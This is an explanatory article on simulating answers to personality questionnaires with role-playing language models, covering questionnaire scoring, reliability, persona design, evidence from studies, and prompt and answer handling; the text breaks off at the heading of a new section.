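# Simulating answers to personality questionnaires with role-playing language models

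## Personality questionnaires, role-play prompts and what it means for answers to match

A personality questionnaire is a list of short statements about how a person usually acts or feels, each with the same few answer options. Psychologists turn the answers into scores on traits such as extraversion. In recent years researchers have started giving the same statements to large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT, and instructing them to answer as a described person would. Researchers can use the simulated answers to fill in for people who skipped a questionnaire or populations that nobody surveyed, or to run a pilot before paying for a study. How good the answers are depends heavily on their purpose, because they can match real ones in one respect and not at all in another.

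### From ticks to a trait score

Much of this work uses questionnaires for the Big Five, the most common scheme for describing personality. *Assessing the Structure of the Five Factor Model of Personality (IPIP-NEO-120)* lists the five traits as neuroticism, extraversion, openness, agreeableness and conscientiousness. One example is the 50-statement Big Five questionnaire from the International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a public-domain collection of more than 3,000 statements. It has ten statements for each trait, but it measures neuroticism in reverse, as Emotional Stability, and calls openness Intellect/Imagination. Respondents rate how well each statement, or item, describes them on a five-step scale from "Very Inaccurate" to "Very Accurate".

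Scoring is addition with one catch. On most items agreement counts towards a higher score, or at least one would expect so, but on the reverse-keyed items it counts towards a lower one. The IPIP scoring rule flips those, so that "Very Accurate" earns 1 point instead of 5. On a 1-to-5 scale this means replacing an answer *x* with 6 − *x*. Here are four of the ten Extraversion items, with invented answers from someone quiet who is nonetheless at ease in company:

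| Item | Keying | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Am the life of the party | + | 2 (Moderately Inaccurate) | 2 |
| Don't talk a lot | − | 4 (Moderately Accurate) | 2 |
| Feel comfortable around people | + | 4 (Moderately Accurate) | 4 |
| Keep in the background | − | 5 (Very Accurate) | 1 |

The points add up to 9, below the midpoint of 12 on a scale from 4 to 20. Someone who forgot to flip the two reverse-keyed items would get 15 and classify the same person as an extravert.

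Reverse-keying also offers some protection against respondents who agree with everything. Someone who answers "Very Accurate" to all fifty items gets 30 out of 50 for Extraversion, exactly the midpoint, because five of its ten items are reverse-keyed. But eight of the ten Emotional Stability items are reverse-keyed, so the same person scores 18 there and looks rather neurotic. According to IPIP, mixing reverse-keyed and ordinary items also keeps respondents reading. It advises, based on experience with human respondents, that the order of the items and the number of answer options make little difference to results.

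Is the sum worth anything? Psychologists usually start with internal consistency, how strongly the items of one scale vary together. The common index is Cronbach's alpha. For a scale of *k* items,

α = *k* / (*k* − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score).

If the items are uncorrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances and alpha is 0. If they rise and fall together across people, the variance of the total is much larger than that sum, and alpha approaches 1. A common rule of thumb is that alpha should be at least .70. But alpha also increases with the number of items. If items have equal variance and an average correlation of .10, alpha is .53 for a ten-item scale and .92 for a hundred-item scale. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a review of questionnaire studies, reports good internal consistency for the 50-item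 IPIP questionnaire in several countries, but average alphas of only .61 in a Ukrainian sample and .56 in a Malaysian sample for a 20-item version.

Retest reliability is a more direct check. The same people answer the same items again after a short interval, and the researcher correlates the two sets of scores. In *Test-retest reliability of the HEXACO-100*, Henry, Thielmann and colleagues (2022) did this with 416 people, using a questionnaire that measures six broad traits, each divided into narrower facets. After about 13 days, the median correlation was .88 for the broad traits, .81 for the facets and .65 for single items. Retest reliability can be much higher than alpha. The Unconventionality facet had an alpha of .54 but a retest correlation of .78, because people answered its four items much as they had two weeks before, even though the items are only loosely related to each other.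 Retest reliability was also a better guide to how well people's descriptions of themselves match an acquaintance's. Across facets, it correlated .69 with that agreement in earlier data, while alpha from the same 416 people correlated −.07.

The figure of .65 matters when judging a simulation. People do not answer individual questions very consistently, and no simulation can predict more than the part of a person's answer that recurs when the person answers again.

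A perfectly repeatable score may still lack validity, meaning that it measures the wrong thing. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, divide validity into the standard three kinds. Convergent validity means that a scale correlates with other measures of the same trait, discriminant validity that it does not correlate strongly with measures of different traits, and criterion validity that it relates to outside facts the trait should bear on. Researchers dispute the criterion validity of the Big Five. *Assessing the Structure of the Five Factor Model* points to links with income and education in Swedish national data, whereas Stankov (2023), in *Intelligence, Personality, and the Prediction of Life Outcomes*, considers the case for predicting life outcomes from Big Five scores poorly supported. The dispute also applies to simulated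 answers, since even a flawless simulation would only reproduce how people fill in the questionnaire.

### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, written p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁). Software draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) illustrates how the earlier text changes these probabilities with the phrase "Can you come", after which "home" is likely and "bananas" is not. Changing "come" to "eat" reverses this. When the text ends with a questionnaire item and a request for a number from 1 to 5, the answer amounts to a random draw from five options with unequal probabilities.

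Temperature is a setting that adjusts the probabilities from which a model's answer is drawn. It raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Suppose a model gives "4" a probability of 0.6, "3" a probability of 0.3 and "5" a probability of 0.1. At *T* = 1 these probabilities are unchanged. At *T* = 0.5 they become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at *T* = 2 they become 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As *T* approaches zero, the probability of "4" approaches 1. Temperature can only widen or narrow a spread that already exists, and often there is hardly any. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, gave GPT-4o 100 combinations of a described person and a survey item, 50 times each, at temperature 1.0. In 57 combinations, all 50 answers were identical.

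Many current models no longer let users set the temperature. According to Nette's *Options and Reasoning Effort*, part of the documentation of a programming framework, the newest Claude models and OpenAI's models from GPT-5.1 on reject requests that contain a temperature, while Gemini silently ignores it. However, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, lists GPT-5.2 as accepting a temperature when its reasoning is switched off. The outcome can also depend on the service used to reach the model. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, ignores the setting for Claude Opus 4.7. Silently ignoring the temperature is worse for research than rejecting the request, because a study can then report a temperature that had no effect.

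Role-playing adds text before the questionnaire item. One prompt that Serapio-García and colleagues used begins by telling the model to match a description of someone who works in an animal shelter, loves mushroom ravioli, has never met their father and has a mother who works at a bank. The prompt then gives the item, "I value cooperation over competition", and a five-point scale. The description is the persona, and the number the model returns is a role-played answer.

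*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an explanation of why role-play prompts might work, one that many others had sketched before. A model first learns to predict an enormous body of text, and predicting how a speech or a forum quarrel continues requires some representation of the people in it. Later training refines one character, the helpful Assistant that chatbot users meet. On this account, the capacity to play other people comes from the first stage, and a role-play prompt draws on it even though later training has favoured the Assistant. Marks, Lindsey and Olah are unsure how complete the account is.

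A four-sentence persona fits many people, most of whom would answer differently. The prompt above, for example, contains nothing about cooperation. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes the model as holding a distribution of characters consistent with the text so far. The paper illustrates this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, questions it, has it reveal the object, and then regenerates that last reply. Sometimes the new reply names a different object that also fits everything before it, because no object was ever fixed. Similarly, two separate calls with the same persona and item can fill in the missing facts differently. Researchers summarise how much this matters with ICC(1), the share of answer variance that lies between personas rather than between repeats of one persona.

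### The first silicon samples, and three things people want from them

The practice began with political surveys. In 2022 Argyle and colleagues circulated *Out of One, Many*, which the journal *Political Analysis* published the following year. They took real respondents to American surveys, including the American National Election Studies, and turned each one's recorded traits, such as race, gender, age, ideology and party, into a short first-person backstory. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, then continued each backstory at a temperature of 0.7, producing one simulated subject per real one. The team called the result a silicon sample. They used the term algorithmic fidelity for the degree to which a model reproduces the relationships among ideas, attitudes and social contexts in human groups. Taking the backstories from a representative survey also helped correct for skew in the model's opinions.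 People who write on the internet are not representative of the public, so a model's unprompted opinions aren't either. If the model gets the voting behaviour of each kind of person, P(vote | backstory), about right, then giving it backstories in their true proportions corrects the total. The method depends on that condition, which Argyle and colleagues wanted tested afresh for each topic. They also stated that algorithmic fidelity does not imply an ability to simulate a specific individual.

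Imitating a population was the original aim and remains a common one. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a commercial case in which simulated answers to 57 surveys about personal-care products ranked the products by purchase intent about 90% as reliably as a repeat of the human survey would. The paper also cites a weaker result from the European Social Survey, where simulated and real country averages were uncorrelated (a median of −0.03) until the prompt named the respondent's country. Naming the country raised the median correlation to 0.52, though some items still correlated much more strongly than others.

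Other researchers want to imitate individual real people. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, describe the best-known attempt, in which Park and colleagues built simulations of about 1,000 people from material that included two-hour interviews. The simulations reproduced those people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. Imitating an individual is much harder than matching a population, and a small table will show why it is easy to overrate success at it.

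A third use, generating training data, hardly resembles simulation. In *Ask, Answer, and Detect*, Lyu and Zhang (2025) wanted a small model that infers a personality type from someone's social media posts. Their data had posts and a type label for each user but no questionnaire answers. So they gave a large model the posts and the label, had it role-play the user through a questionnaire several times, and averaged the answers. They then trained the small model to predict both the averaged answers and the label, and no longer needed the large model after training. On two datasets, their system beat the best earlier ones by 13.60% and 19.72% in relative terms. This test measures whether the system infers the type correctly, so the system could do well even if the real users would have answered the questionnaire quite differently. Because the prompt included the label, the role-played answers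 may partly just restate it item by item, which is useful for training but is no evidence about the users.

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) sorts research uses of language models by the evidence each requires. A research tool needs to do its task accurately, while a human simulator needs much more, including proof that its aggregate outputs correspond to data from a defined population. Training labels fit best under tools, and silicon samples under simulators. Imitating a single person goes beyond even Lin's requirements for simulators, which concern aggregates.

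### Four kinds of match

When real and simulated answers are available for the same people and the same items, the loosest comparison is whether the average simulated answer to each item equals the item mean, the average human answer. Argyle and colleagues did well on this comparison. GPT-3's average probability of a vote for Mitt Romney in 2012 was 0.391, compared with 0.404 among survey respondents. For Donald Trump in 2016, it was 0.432, compared with 0.477.

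Two sets of answers can have the same mean but very different distributions. If half of a group answers 1 and the other half answers 5, the mean is 3, the same as if everyone answers 3. Distributions match only when the same share of people choose each answer option. Simulated answers commonly vary too little. In three of the four datasets that Ahn and colleagues analysed, the standard deviation of simulated answers to a typical item was only 0.49 to 0.63 times that of human answers.

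A simulated sample should also reproduce the correlations between items at about their human strength, such as the tendency of people who start conversations to talk at parties. Argyle and colleagues called this pattern correspondence and tested it by giving GPT-3 eleven of a respondent's survey answers and having it produce the twelfth. The associations between answers (measured by Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1) differed from the human ones by only −0.026 on average. Correlations in personality questionnaires have proved harder to reproduce. When Petrov, Serapio-García and Rentfrow (2024), in *Limited ability of LLMs to simulate human psychological behaviours*, gave GPT-4 personas built mostly from real people's demographics, only 4 of 13 scales reached an alpha of .70. GPT-4 dates from 2023, but newer models have not closed the gap between simulated and human samples in general. *The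 conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), which compares the whole geometry of relations and calls this relational fidelity, tried two ways of generating samples with GPT-5.4 and found that both diverged meaningfully from its human data.

Matching individuals is the strictest demand. A person's answer to an item is the item's mean plus that person's deviation from it. A simulation that imitates individuals has to get each person's deviation right on every item.

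The table below shows three invented people's answers to two IPIP items. These answers are also the predictions of a hypothetical model that gets all six right. A sorting error then moves every row of predictions down by one, and the bottom row to the top. The last two columns hold a third set of predictions, which predicts the item's mean answer for everyone.

| | Real: Start conversations | Real: Worry about things | Shuffled: Start conversations | Shuffled: Worry about things | Mean for all: Start conversations | Mean for all: Worry about things |
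|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Ben | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Cem | 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Mean | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Standard deviation | 1.63 | 0.82 | 1.63 | 0.82 | 0 | 0 |

The shuffle doesn't change either item's mean or spread, because each column still contains the same three numbers. The correlation between the items also stays at −0.5, because each row moved as a whole. The predictions therefore still pass every check on the population, but they no longer match the individuals. Ana, who starts conversations all the time, now has the prediction of a person who never does. Within each item, the correlation between predictions and real answers has dropped from 1 to −0.5. (With only three people, a full rotation always gives −0.5. Over many random shuffles, the average is zero.)

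Shuffling only one column has a different effect. If the conversation answers stay in place but Ana gets Ben's worry score, Ben gets Cem's and Cem gets Ana's, the means and spreads still match perfectly, and so do the individual answers to the first item. But the correlation between the two items changes from −0.5 to +1, so the more sociable people are now the ones who worry more.

The last two columns contain no information about any individual. Their average error is 1 point per answer, compared with 2 for the shuffled predictions. A prediction that treats everyone alike can have a fairly low average error because most people are not far from the mean. So a high accuracy score does not show that a simulation can tell people apart.

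Ahn and colleagues ran the shuffle on real data, using answers from 1,728 people to 133 items. They subtracted each item's human mean from both the answers and the predictions, then squared the correlation between the remainders. GPT-4.1, given a long record of each person's earlier survey answers as the persona, scored 4.44%. When they reassigned the predictions among people in the same study 10,000 times, the score never exceeded 0.036%. The model's predictions therefore reflected some information about the individuals, though not much.

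Predictions can also be shuffled within groups instead of across the whole population. Swapping predictions between two strong Democrats leaves the average for strong Democrats unchanged, but swapping a strong Democrat's prediction with a Republican's does not. Much of what looks like accuracy about individuals may come from accuracy about groups. In Argyle and colleagues' 2020 voting data, the correlation between GPT-3's predicted votes and respondents' reported votes was 0.94 overall and about 1.00 among strong partisans, whose party nearly determines their vote, but only 0.02 among pure independents.

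Which features of human answers a simulation must match depends on the study's purpose. Estimating a population average requires matching only the item means, while describing how opinion divides requires matching the distributions. Studying how traits are related requires matching the relations between items, and standing in for a particular person requires matching that person's own answers. Researchers mostly check item means, which are the easiest to match. Of 52 empirical papers that Ahn and colleagues reviewed, 35 went no further and 11 stopped at distributions. The other six compared predictions with each participant's own answers, but none reported how well the item mean alone would have predicted those answers.

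## Describing the person in the prompt

Researchers who ask a model to play a person must decide what to tell it about that person. The options range from nothing to the transcript of a two-hour interview. Richer descriptions take more effort to collect. They often improve the answers, but the evidence is less complete than it looks, mainly because few researchers have described the same people in several ways and compared the results.

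### Six descriptions of one person

The table introduces Joan, an invented school caretaker, in the way that six different prompts might.

| Kind of persona | What the prompt tells the model | What the researcher needs first |
|---|---|---|
| None | "Answer as a typical British adult would." | Nothing |
| Demographics | "You are a divorced woman of 41 from Hull with one child. You left school at 18 and work as a school caretaker." | A survey record |
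| Graded adjectives | "You are a bit introverted, very organized and a bit anxious." | Joan's trait scores, or a guess at them |
| Invented biography | "Joan has looked after the same school for years. She keeps in the background at parties and does crosswords in the boiler room." | Nothing, or a few facts to build on |
| Her own writing | "Boiler packed in at six this morning. Fixed it before the kids came, but I'd been awake since three fretting." | Her posts, letters or diary |
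| Interview | On what she finds hard about friendship: "I never ring people, and then I lie awake thinking they've gone off me." | Half an hour or more of her time |

A prompt with no persona is the same for every simulated respondent, so the answers barely differ from one to the next. Petrov and colleagues call this a problem for research, since most statistics need some variation. A persona can add variation even if it has little to do with personality. Serapio-García and colleagues took 50 short self-descriptions from PersonaChat, which crowdworkers wrote to make chatbots' small talk more personal, with lines like "I like to remodel homes". Combining these with different wordings of the instructions gave 1,250 versions of the questionnaire. The descriptions don't come from people who also answered the questionnaire, so nobody can check the simulated answers against real ones.

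Adjectives give much tighter control. Serapio-García and colleagues arranged 104 adjectives in pairs of opposites and added qualifiers to get nine levels. For energy, the levels run from "extremely unenergetic" through "neither unenergetic nor energetic" to "extremely energetic". But the researcher must already know how energetic the person is, so the method is better suited to creating a character with chosen traits than to predicting the answers of someone who skipped the questionnaire. The adjectives can also be very close to the wording of the items. In *Generative Personality Simulation via Theory-Informed Structured Interview*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) tested a prompt that described someone as extremely assertive and extremely energetic. The questionnaire then asked whether the person "has an assertive personality" and "is full of energy".

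Joan's post about the boiler has a different strength, which is that she wrote it without a questionnaire in mind and it still suggests that she worries. But it doesn't show whether she likes poetry, so a model asked about that has to rely on its associations with caretakers from Hull, or with people in general. Lyu and Zhang built their personas from social media posts, and other researchers use a person's answers to a different questionnaire.

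### What a demographic profile adds

In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) gave models progressively more facts about the same people. The data came from 263 Lithuanian employees who answered 68 items on work engagement, job performance and attitudes to change at work. The items do not measure the Big Five, but they have the same format. Thirty-seven models, most of them current in mid-2026, played 100 of these employees at several levels of detail. The researchers scored each simulated sample from 0 to 1 for its similarity to the human sample, using a weighted average of five comparisons: answer distributions, correlations between items, internal consistency, differences between demographic groups, and the strength of the indirect effect of attitudes to change on performance through engagement.

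| What the prompt disclosed | Mean similarity |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond being a Lithuanian employee | about 0.52 |
| Gender and age | 0.67 |
| Gender, age, role and education | 0.61 |
| Full profile of 11 fields | 0.70 |
| Full profile plus a sentence on recent changes at work | 0.70 |

The full profile raised the score by an average of 0.18 compared with no profile. Most of that gain appeared once the profile included gender and age, and adding role and education reversed some of it. The effect varied widely between models. DeepSeek V4-Pro's score rose by 0.61 with the full profile, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell by 0.02.

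This pattern is strange if a profile helps by giving the model information about what such people tend to think. Gender made no significant difference to any of the human scale scores, and when Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė changed only the gender in a profile, the simulated answers moved by 0.06 human standard deviations. Age may have had a larger effect, since they did not change it separately. But much of the gain may instead have come from no longer sending 100 identical prompts, and almost any facts might have worked. The dip is harder to explain. Changing the role moved the answers most, by 0.49 standard deviations, so perhaps role has too much influence when the prompt includes little else about the person.

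A test without a language model also suggests that the profile contains little information about the answers. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė used a Gaussian copula, a statistical model that reproduces each item's answer distribution and the correlations between items. It scored 0.936 without profiles. When they gave it the same 11 profile fields and tested it on people whose answers were not used to fit it, it scored 0.929. The fields did help it reproduce differences between demographic groups, but that component has a weight of only 0.10 in the total score.

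The profile's format also affects scores. Rewriting the profile as a prose paragraph raised or lowered a typical model's score by 0.05, and changed one model's by 0.20. The models' rankings under the two formats correlated at only 0.51. Some of these differences may come from content rather than format, because the prose version left out two fields about changes at work. Still, a small difference between two models under one format is weak evidence that one is better.

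Petrov and colleagues had already found in 2024 that demographic profiles were inadequate for simulating answers to personality questionnaires with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They compared 150 persona descriptions from PersonaChat with 1,000 profiles of real people from a large BBC survey in Britain. The BBC profiles covered age, sex, ethnicity, country, occupation, income, relationship status, number of children, and the person's own and their parents' education. Each model answered 104 items for each persona, in separate calls at temperature 0.

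With the demographic profiles, only 3 of 13 scales reached an alpha of .70 for GPT-3.5 and 4 for GPT-4. With the PersonaChat descriptions, 11 did for GPT-3.5 and all 13 for GPT-4. The demographic personas also tended to describe themselves flatteringly, as agreeable, conscientious, extraverted, open and calm. GPT-4's answers were too muddled for the standard statistical test of the five-trait structure to produce a solution.

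So four or five sentences of small talk produce more internally consistent answers than a page of facts about a real person. Petrov and colleagues plausibly suggest that this is because demographics are only weakly related to personality, while a sentence about someone's habits gives the model something it can apply to many items. If the persona says that someone loves parties, the answers to all the extraversion items move together and alpha rises. Saying that someone is 52 and earns an average salary has no such effect.

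High alpha shows only that the answers are consistent, though. The PersonaChat personas produced much stronger correlations between the five traits than exist among people, as if each character were either good or bad all round. Their accuracy could not be checked, because there were no real answers to compare them with. The demographic profiles did have real answers, and GPT-4's simulated trait scores differed from the real ones by an average of 0.62 points on a five-point scale. The error tended to be larger for people who were less agreeable, less conscientious or more neurotic, which fits the tendency of the simulated answers to be flattering.

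### Interviews against adjectives and small talk

Interviews are the obvious remedy, since people mention their habits and worries when asked about their lives. Wang and colleagues developed an interview for this purpose. Four personality researchers adapted questions from earlier life-story interviews and from a structured interview on the Big Five. They avoided simply turning questionnaire items into questions, because "Do you value artistic, aesthetic experiences?" usually gets a yes or a no. The topics of the final 32 questions include school, childhood heroes, jobs, friendships and fears. Online, 357 students and working adults answered them in 34 minutes on average and also filled in a 60-item Big Five questionnaire.

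The transcripts contain details that no one would put in an invented persona. One participant claims to put others first and, in the next answer, admits to being too self-centred. A list of five adjectives rarely contains such a contradiction. However, the model received the whole transcript with each item, so the interview prompts for the questionnaire came to about 34.5 million tokens, compared with 2.6 million for PersonaChat descriptions and 2.3 million for adjectives.

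Seven models, from the small Mistral-7B to GPT-4o, played these participants at temperature 0. The average correlation between simulated and self-reported scores ranged from 0.43 to 0.52 across models. Three doctoral students had read transcripts from an earlier field test and rated the participants' personalities, and their ratings correlated 0.36 with self-reports. The comparison with the models is imperfect because the students rated different people on a questionnaire of only 15 items. Wang and colleagues also compared their results with those of Park and colleagues, whose interviews took two hours. With GPT-4o, the shorter interview gave higher correlations for three of the five traits, but the participants were again different, so this is weaker evidence for the shorter interview than a direct trial would be. Determining whether such correlations mean that a model has captured the individual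 is harder and requires better baselines.

The larger part of the study asked whether interview personas produce a more realistic population than the alternatives. Wang and colleagues compared the 357 interviews with 300 PersonaChat descriptions and 300 adjective prompts, using the answers of 1,559 other people as the human standard. Average answers hardly distinguished the three methods. Variation did. To measure it, the researchers calculated the standard deviation of each item in the human sample and in the simulated one, and then correlated the two lists:

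HAI = corr(σ_human,i , σ_model,i), taken across items *i*.

The Heterogeneity Alignment Index (HAI) is high if the items on which people differ most are also those on which the simulated respondents differ most. The interview personas scored far higher on it than either alternative, whether the researchers used items, trait scores or narrower facet scores.

The index is a correlation, so it ignores overall scale. If every simulated standard deviation were half the human one, the index would still be 1. Wang and colleagues therefore also compared the sizes of the standard deviations. Interviews and adjectives both came much closer to the human values than PersonaChat did. Together, the two measures distinguish the methods quite well. PersonaChat characters were too alike, probably because a line like "I wear a lot of leather" reveals little about tidiness or anxiety. Adjectives produced roughly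 enough variation, but in the wrong places, with too many simulated people at the extremes.

This need not contradict Petrov and colleagues, who got good internal consistency from PersonaChat descriptions. Alpha, the measure of internal consistency, is a ratio of variances, so halving everyone's distance from the average leaves it unchanged. A sample can therefore be very consistent even when the people in it are much too similar.

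The interviews had a smaller advantage in reproducing the questionnaire's structure than the headline result suggests. Wang and colleagues measured how strongly each item reflects its facet, such as sociability within extraversion, and compared the pattern with that in human answers, using an index where 1 means the same proportions. GPT-4o scored between 0.97 and 1.00 on the three extraversion facets with all three kinds of persona. The large failures came from the small Llama 3 8B, which scored −0.78 on sociability with PersonaChat descriptions and −0.81 with adjectives, but 1.00 with interviews. A rich persona may therefore matter most for a weak model. In the tests of overall model fit, PersonaChat did about as well as the interviews, and only the adjectives did clearly worse.

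The third experiment concerned self-reported behaviour at work. Participants had stated how often in the past year they had done things like helping a new colleague settle in or wasting the employer's supplies, and the models answered the same questions from the transcripts. For all five traits except openness, the simulated links between personality and conduct mostly ran in the same direction as the human ones. The simulated links were often too strong. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models rely on a typical or idealised picture of, say, a conscientious worker, whereas real conscientious workers sometimes phone in sick when they are well. Nobody observed actual behaviour, so the result only concerns whether simulated answers about personality and conduct relate to each other as human answers do.

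It is unclear how much of the interviews' success comes from their richness, because the three methods also differed in other ways. The transcripts came from 357 real people and so reflected combinations of traits that real people have. Each adjective prompt set the level of a single trait and left the other four to the model. An adjective prompt that specified all five traits, at levels taken from real people's scores, would have been a stronger baseline. It is also unclear which parts of the interview matter. Leaving out any one question generally changed the share of variance explained in trait scores by no more than 0.01. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the questions complement each other, but it could equally mean that they overlap and that a much shorter interview would do nearly as well.

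*Leveraging Interview-Informed LLMs to Model Survey Responses* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) avoided the problem of comparing different people by using four prompts for each person, though it covered only 19 people. All of them worked in American after-school programmes, had given interviews of 15 to 25 minutes, and had answered 15 items on why they exercise, which measure motivation rather than personality. Every prompt gave GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet the background of the study and the items. One prompt added nothing more, and the other three added the person's demographics, the interview, or both.

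The correlations between simulated and real answers ranged from 0.5 to 0.73 across all models and prompts. Interviews raised them, demographics alone raised them only slightly, and adding demographics to an interview made little difference. Even with no information about the person, the models reached at least 0.5, which they can only have done by predicting which items people generally agree with, such as valuing the benefits of exercise, and which they reject. Only the improvement over that baseline is due to the persona.

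More text did not always improve accuracy. Longer interviews went with slightly larger errors, although with 19 people that could easily be chance. When Zhang and colleagues combined the answers into an index of how self-determined a person's motivation is, more personal information brought only Claude's scores closer to the real ones. An interview about children's activities and job satisfaction may contain little information about whether someone feels guilty after missing a workout.

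### When the biography repeats the questionnaire

Interviews are expensive, but a language model can write a rich-looking biography in seconds. *The Personality Trap* (Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) tested such biographies, starting from 826 sets of answers to a questionnaire with 24 yes-or-no questions. The questionnaire has scales for extraversion, neuroticism and psychoticism (roughly, being tough-minded and antisocial), plus a "lie" scale for detecting people who claim to be implausibly virtuous. Each of five models turned every set of answers into a biography, then read its own biographies and answered the same questionnaire in the role of the person described.

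The prompt told the models not to mention the original questions, but they came close to doing so. One question is "Do you tend to keep in the background on social occasions?", and one biography says its subject "rarely stays in the background during social occasions". Others include opinions on debt, drugs and whether marriage is old-fashioned, which are all questionnaire topics. Few people would bring up all three when introducing themselves. Joan's invented biography in the table above has the same flaw, since it says she keeps in the background at parties and "Keep in the background" is an IPIP extraversion item.

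The models recovered most of the original answers. GPT-4o got 93% right for neuroticism, 98% for both extraversion and psychoticism, and 99% for the lie scale. The lie scale figure is the least impressive, because the original respondents averaged 5.89 out of 6 on that scale, so always giving the virtuous answer would have been right about 98% of the time. For extraversion, always giving the introverted answer would have been right only about 62% of the time, so the biographies clearly conveyed the respondents' answers on that scale.

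Amidei and colleagues read this as evidence that the personas express the intended traits. In one sense they do, but the answers had been written into the biographies, so paraphrasing is enough to explain why the model could reproduce them. A model could score 98% this way with no knowledge of how extraverts behave. The exercise also provides no evidence about real people because, as Amidei and colleagues acknowledge, GPT-4o generated the original 826 sets of answers.

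Amidei and colleagues were aware of the similarity in wording, so they also had the personas answer a 44-item Big Five questionnaire. GPT-4o's extraversion scores on the two questionnaires correlated 0.99, and its neuroticism scores 0.91. They take this to suggest that the traits are embedded more deeply than the wording. But the second questionnaire covers much the same things. A biography that calls someone quiet settles the answer to both "Is talkative" and "Are you a talkative person?" The correlation of 0.99 is also suspiciously high, since when real people took the same questionnaire twice in Henry and colleagues' retest study, the correlation was only 0.88.

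Models also invent personal details when they write biographies. The 24 answers gave no gender, race or politics, but the biographies included them. GPT-4o described 99% of its people as white, and the small Llama 3.2 3B described all of its people as white heterosexual men. When Amidei and colleagues changed the answers to give everyone the maximum psychoticism score, the share of non-binary people rose from 3% to 97% in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's biographies and from 29% to 89% in GPT-4o's. The researchers know of no research linking psychoticism to non-binary gender and fear that the models are reproducing a harmful stereotype. Anyone who uses these biographies to study how gender relates to personality will find a strong relationship that the models invented.

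A persona can share wording with a questionnaire item if the statement came from an independent source. If Joan tells an interviewer that she keeps in the background at parties, that is good evidence about how she would answer the item, because she said it independently of the questionnaire. The same sentence is worthless as evidence if a model derived it from her answer to that item. Researchers therefore need to know where each statement in a persona came from. If questionnaire answers are the only source, they can write the biography from some of the items and test it on others, but they must keep near-synonyms and antonyms in the same half. Otherwise, "quiet" in one half will reveal the answer to "talkative" in the other.

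## Presenting the questionnaire and reading off an answer

Once the persona is ready, the researcher gives the model the questionnaire items and converts its replies into scores. Choices that would hardly matter to a human respondent, such as which end of the scale comes first, can change the results.

### From prompt to score

Here is a complete prompt for Joan, the invented school caretaker, with three items from the 50-item IPIP questionnaire:

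> Answer the questionnaire below as the following person would. Use the whole scale where it fits.
>
> You are a divorced woman of 41 from Hull with one child. You left school at 18 and work as a school caretaker. You once told an interviewer: "I never ring people, and then I lie awake thinking they've gone off me."
>
> How accurately does each statement describe you? 1 = Very Inaccurate, 2 = Moderately Inaccurate, 3 = Neither Accurate Nor Inaccurate, 4 = Moderately Accurate, 5 = Very Accurate.
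>
> 1. Feel comfortable around people.
> 2. Keep in the background.
> 3. Worry about things.
>
> Reply only with a JSON object that gives one whole number per statement, such as {"1": 2, "2": 2, "3": 2}.

JSON is a format that software can read reliably. Suppose the model returns {"1": 3, "2": 4, "3": 5}. The first item adds 3 points to Joan's Extraversion score. The second is reverse-keyed, so the 4 becomes 6 − 4 = 2, which brings her total to 5 on a two-item scale from 2 to 10. The third item is reverse-keyed for Emotional Stability, so the 5 becomes 1.

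The prompt includes neither the traits nor the keying. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also withheld their hypotheses and scale names. If the prompt identified an item as a measure of extraversion, the model could answer for the trait instead of the statement. If it identified reverse-keyed items, the model might reverse its own answers, and the scoring script would then undo the reversal.

Ordinary and reverse-keyed items on the same scale should correlate negatively before the reverse-keyed scores are flipped. Lin cites work in which models agreed with both "I am an introvert" and "I am an extrovert". Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found the expected negative correlation in all 31 models they checked, averaging −0.52, but the correlation for GPT-5.4 mini was only −0.08.

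The prompt includes an instruction to use the whole scale because several models kept answering 3 in pilot runs. The instruction has only a limited effect. When a stronger version asked six models for the natural variability of a real person, the share of answers at the ends of the scale rose from 4% to 10%, compared with 27% among real employees. Overall similarity to the human sample rose from 0.664 to 0.682.

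Sometimes the reply is unusable, as when the model writes that Joan would probably pick 4 or 5 for the second statement. A script that takes the first digit would record a 4, although the reply didn't choose between the two. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė sent such replies back to the model with a stricter reminder, and in the end 99.2% of 22,291 calls gave a complete set of valid answers. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, recorded unreadable answers as missing. Most models had few missing answers, but the small Qwen3.5-9B had nearly 10% missing at a temperature of 1.5.

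Both solutions have a drawback. Asking again means some answers come from a different prompt, and missing answers may not be spread evenly. In Kumagae and Kaneko's tests of reasoning effort, they were concentrated in five questions. Replacing missing answers with 3 would be worse than either solution, because it invents neutral opinions. Kumagae and Kaneko also let the model answer 99 on rating scales if it could not decide. A script that moves out-of-range numbers to the nearest valid option would turn a 99 into the strongest agreement.

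### One call or many

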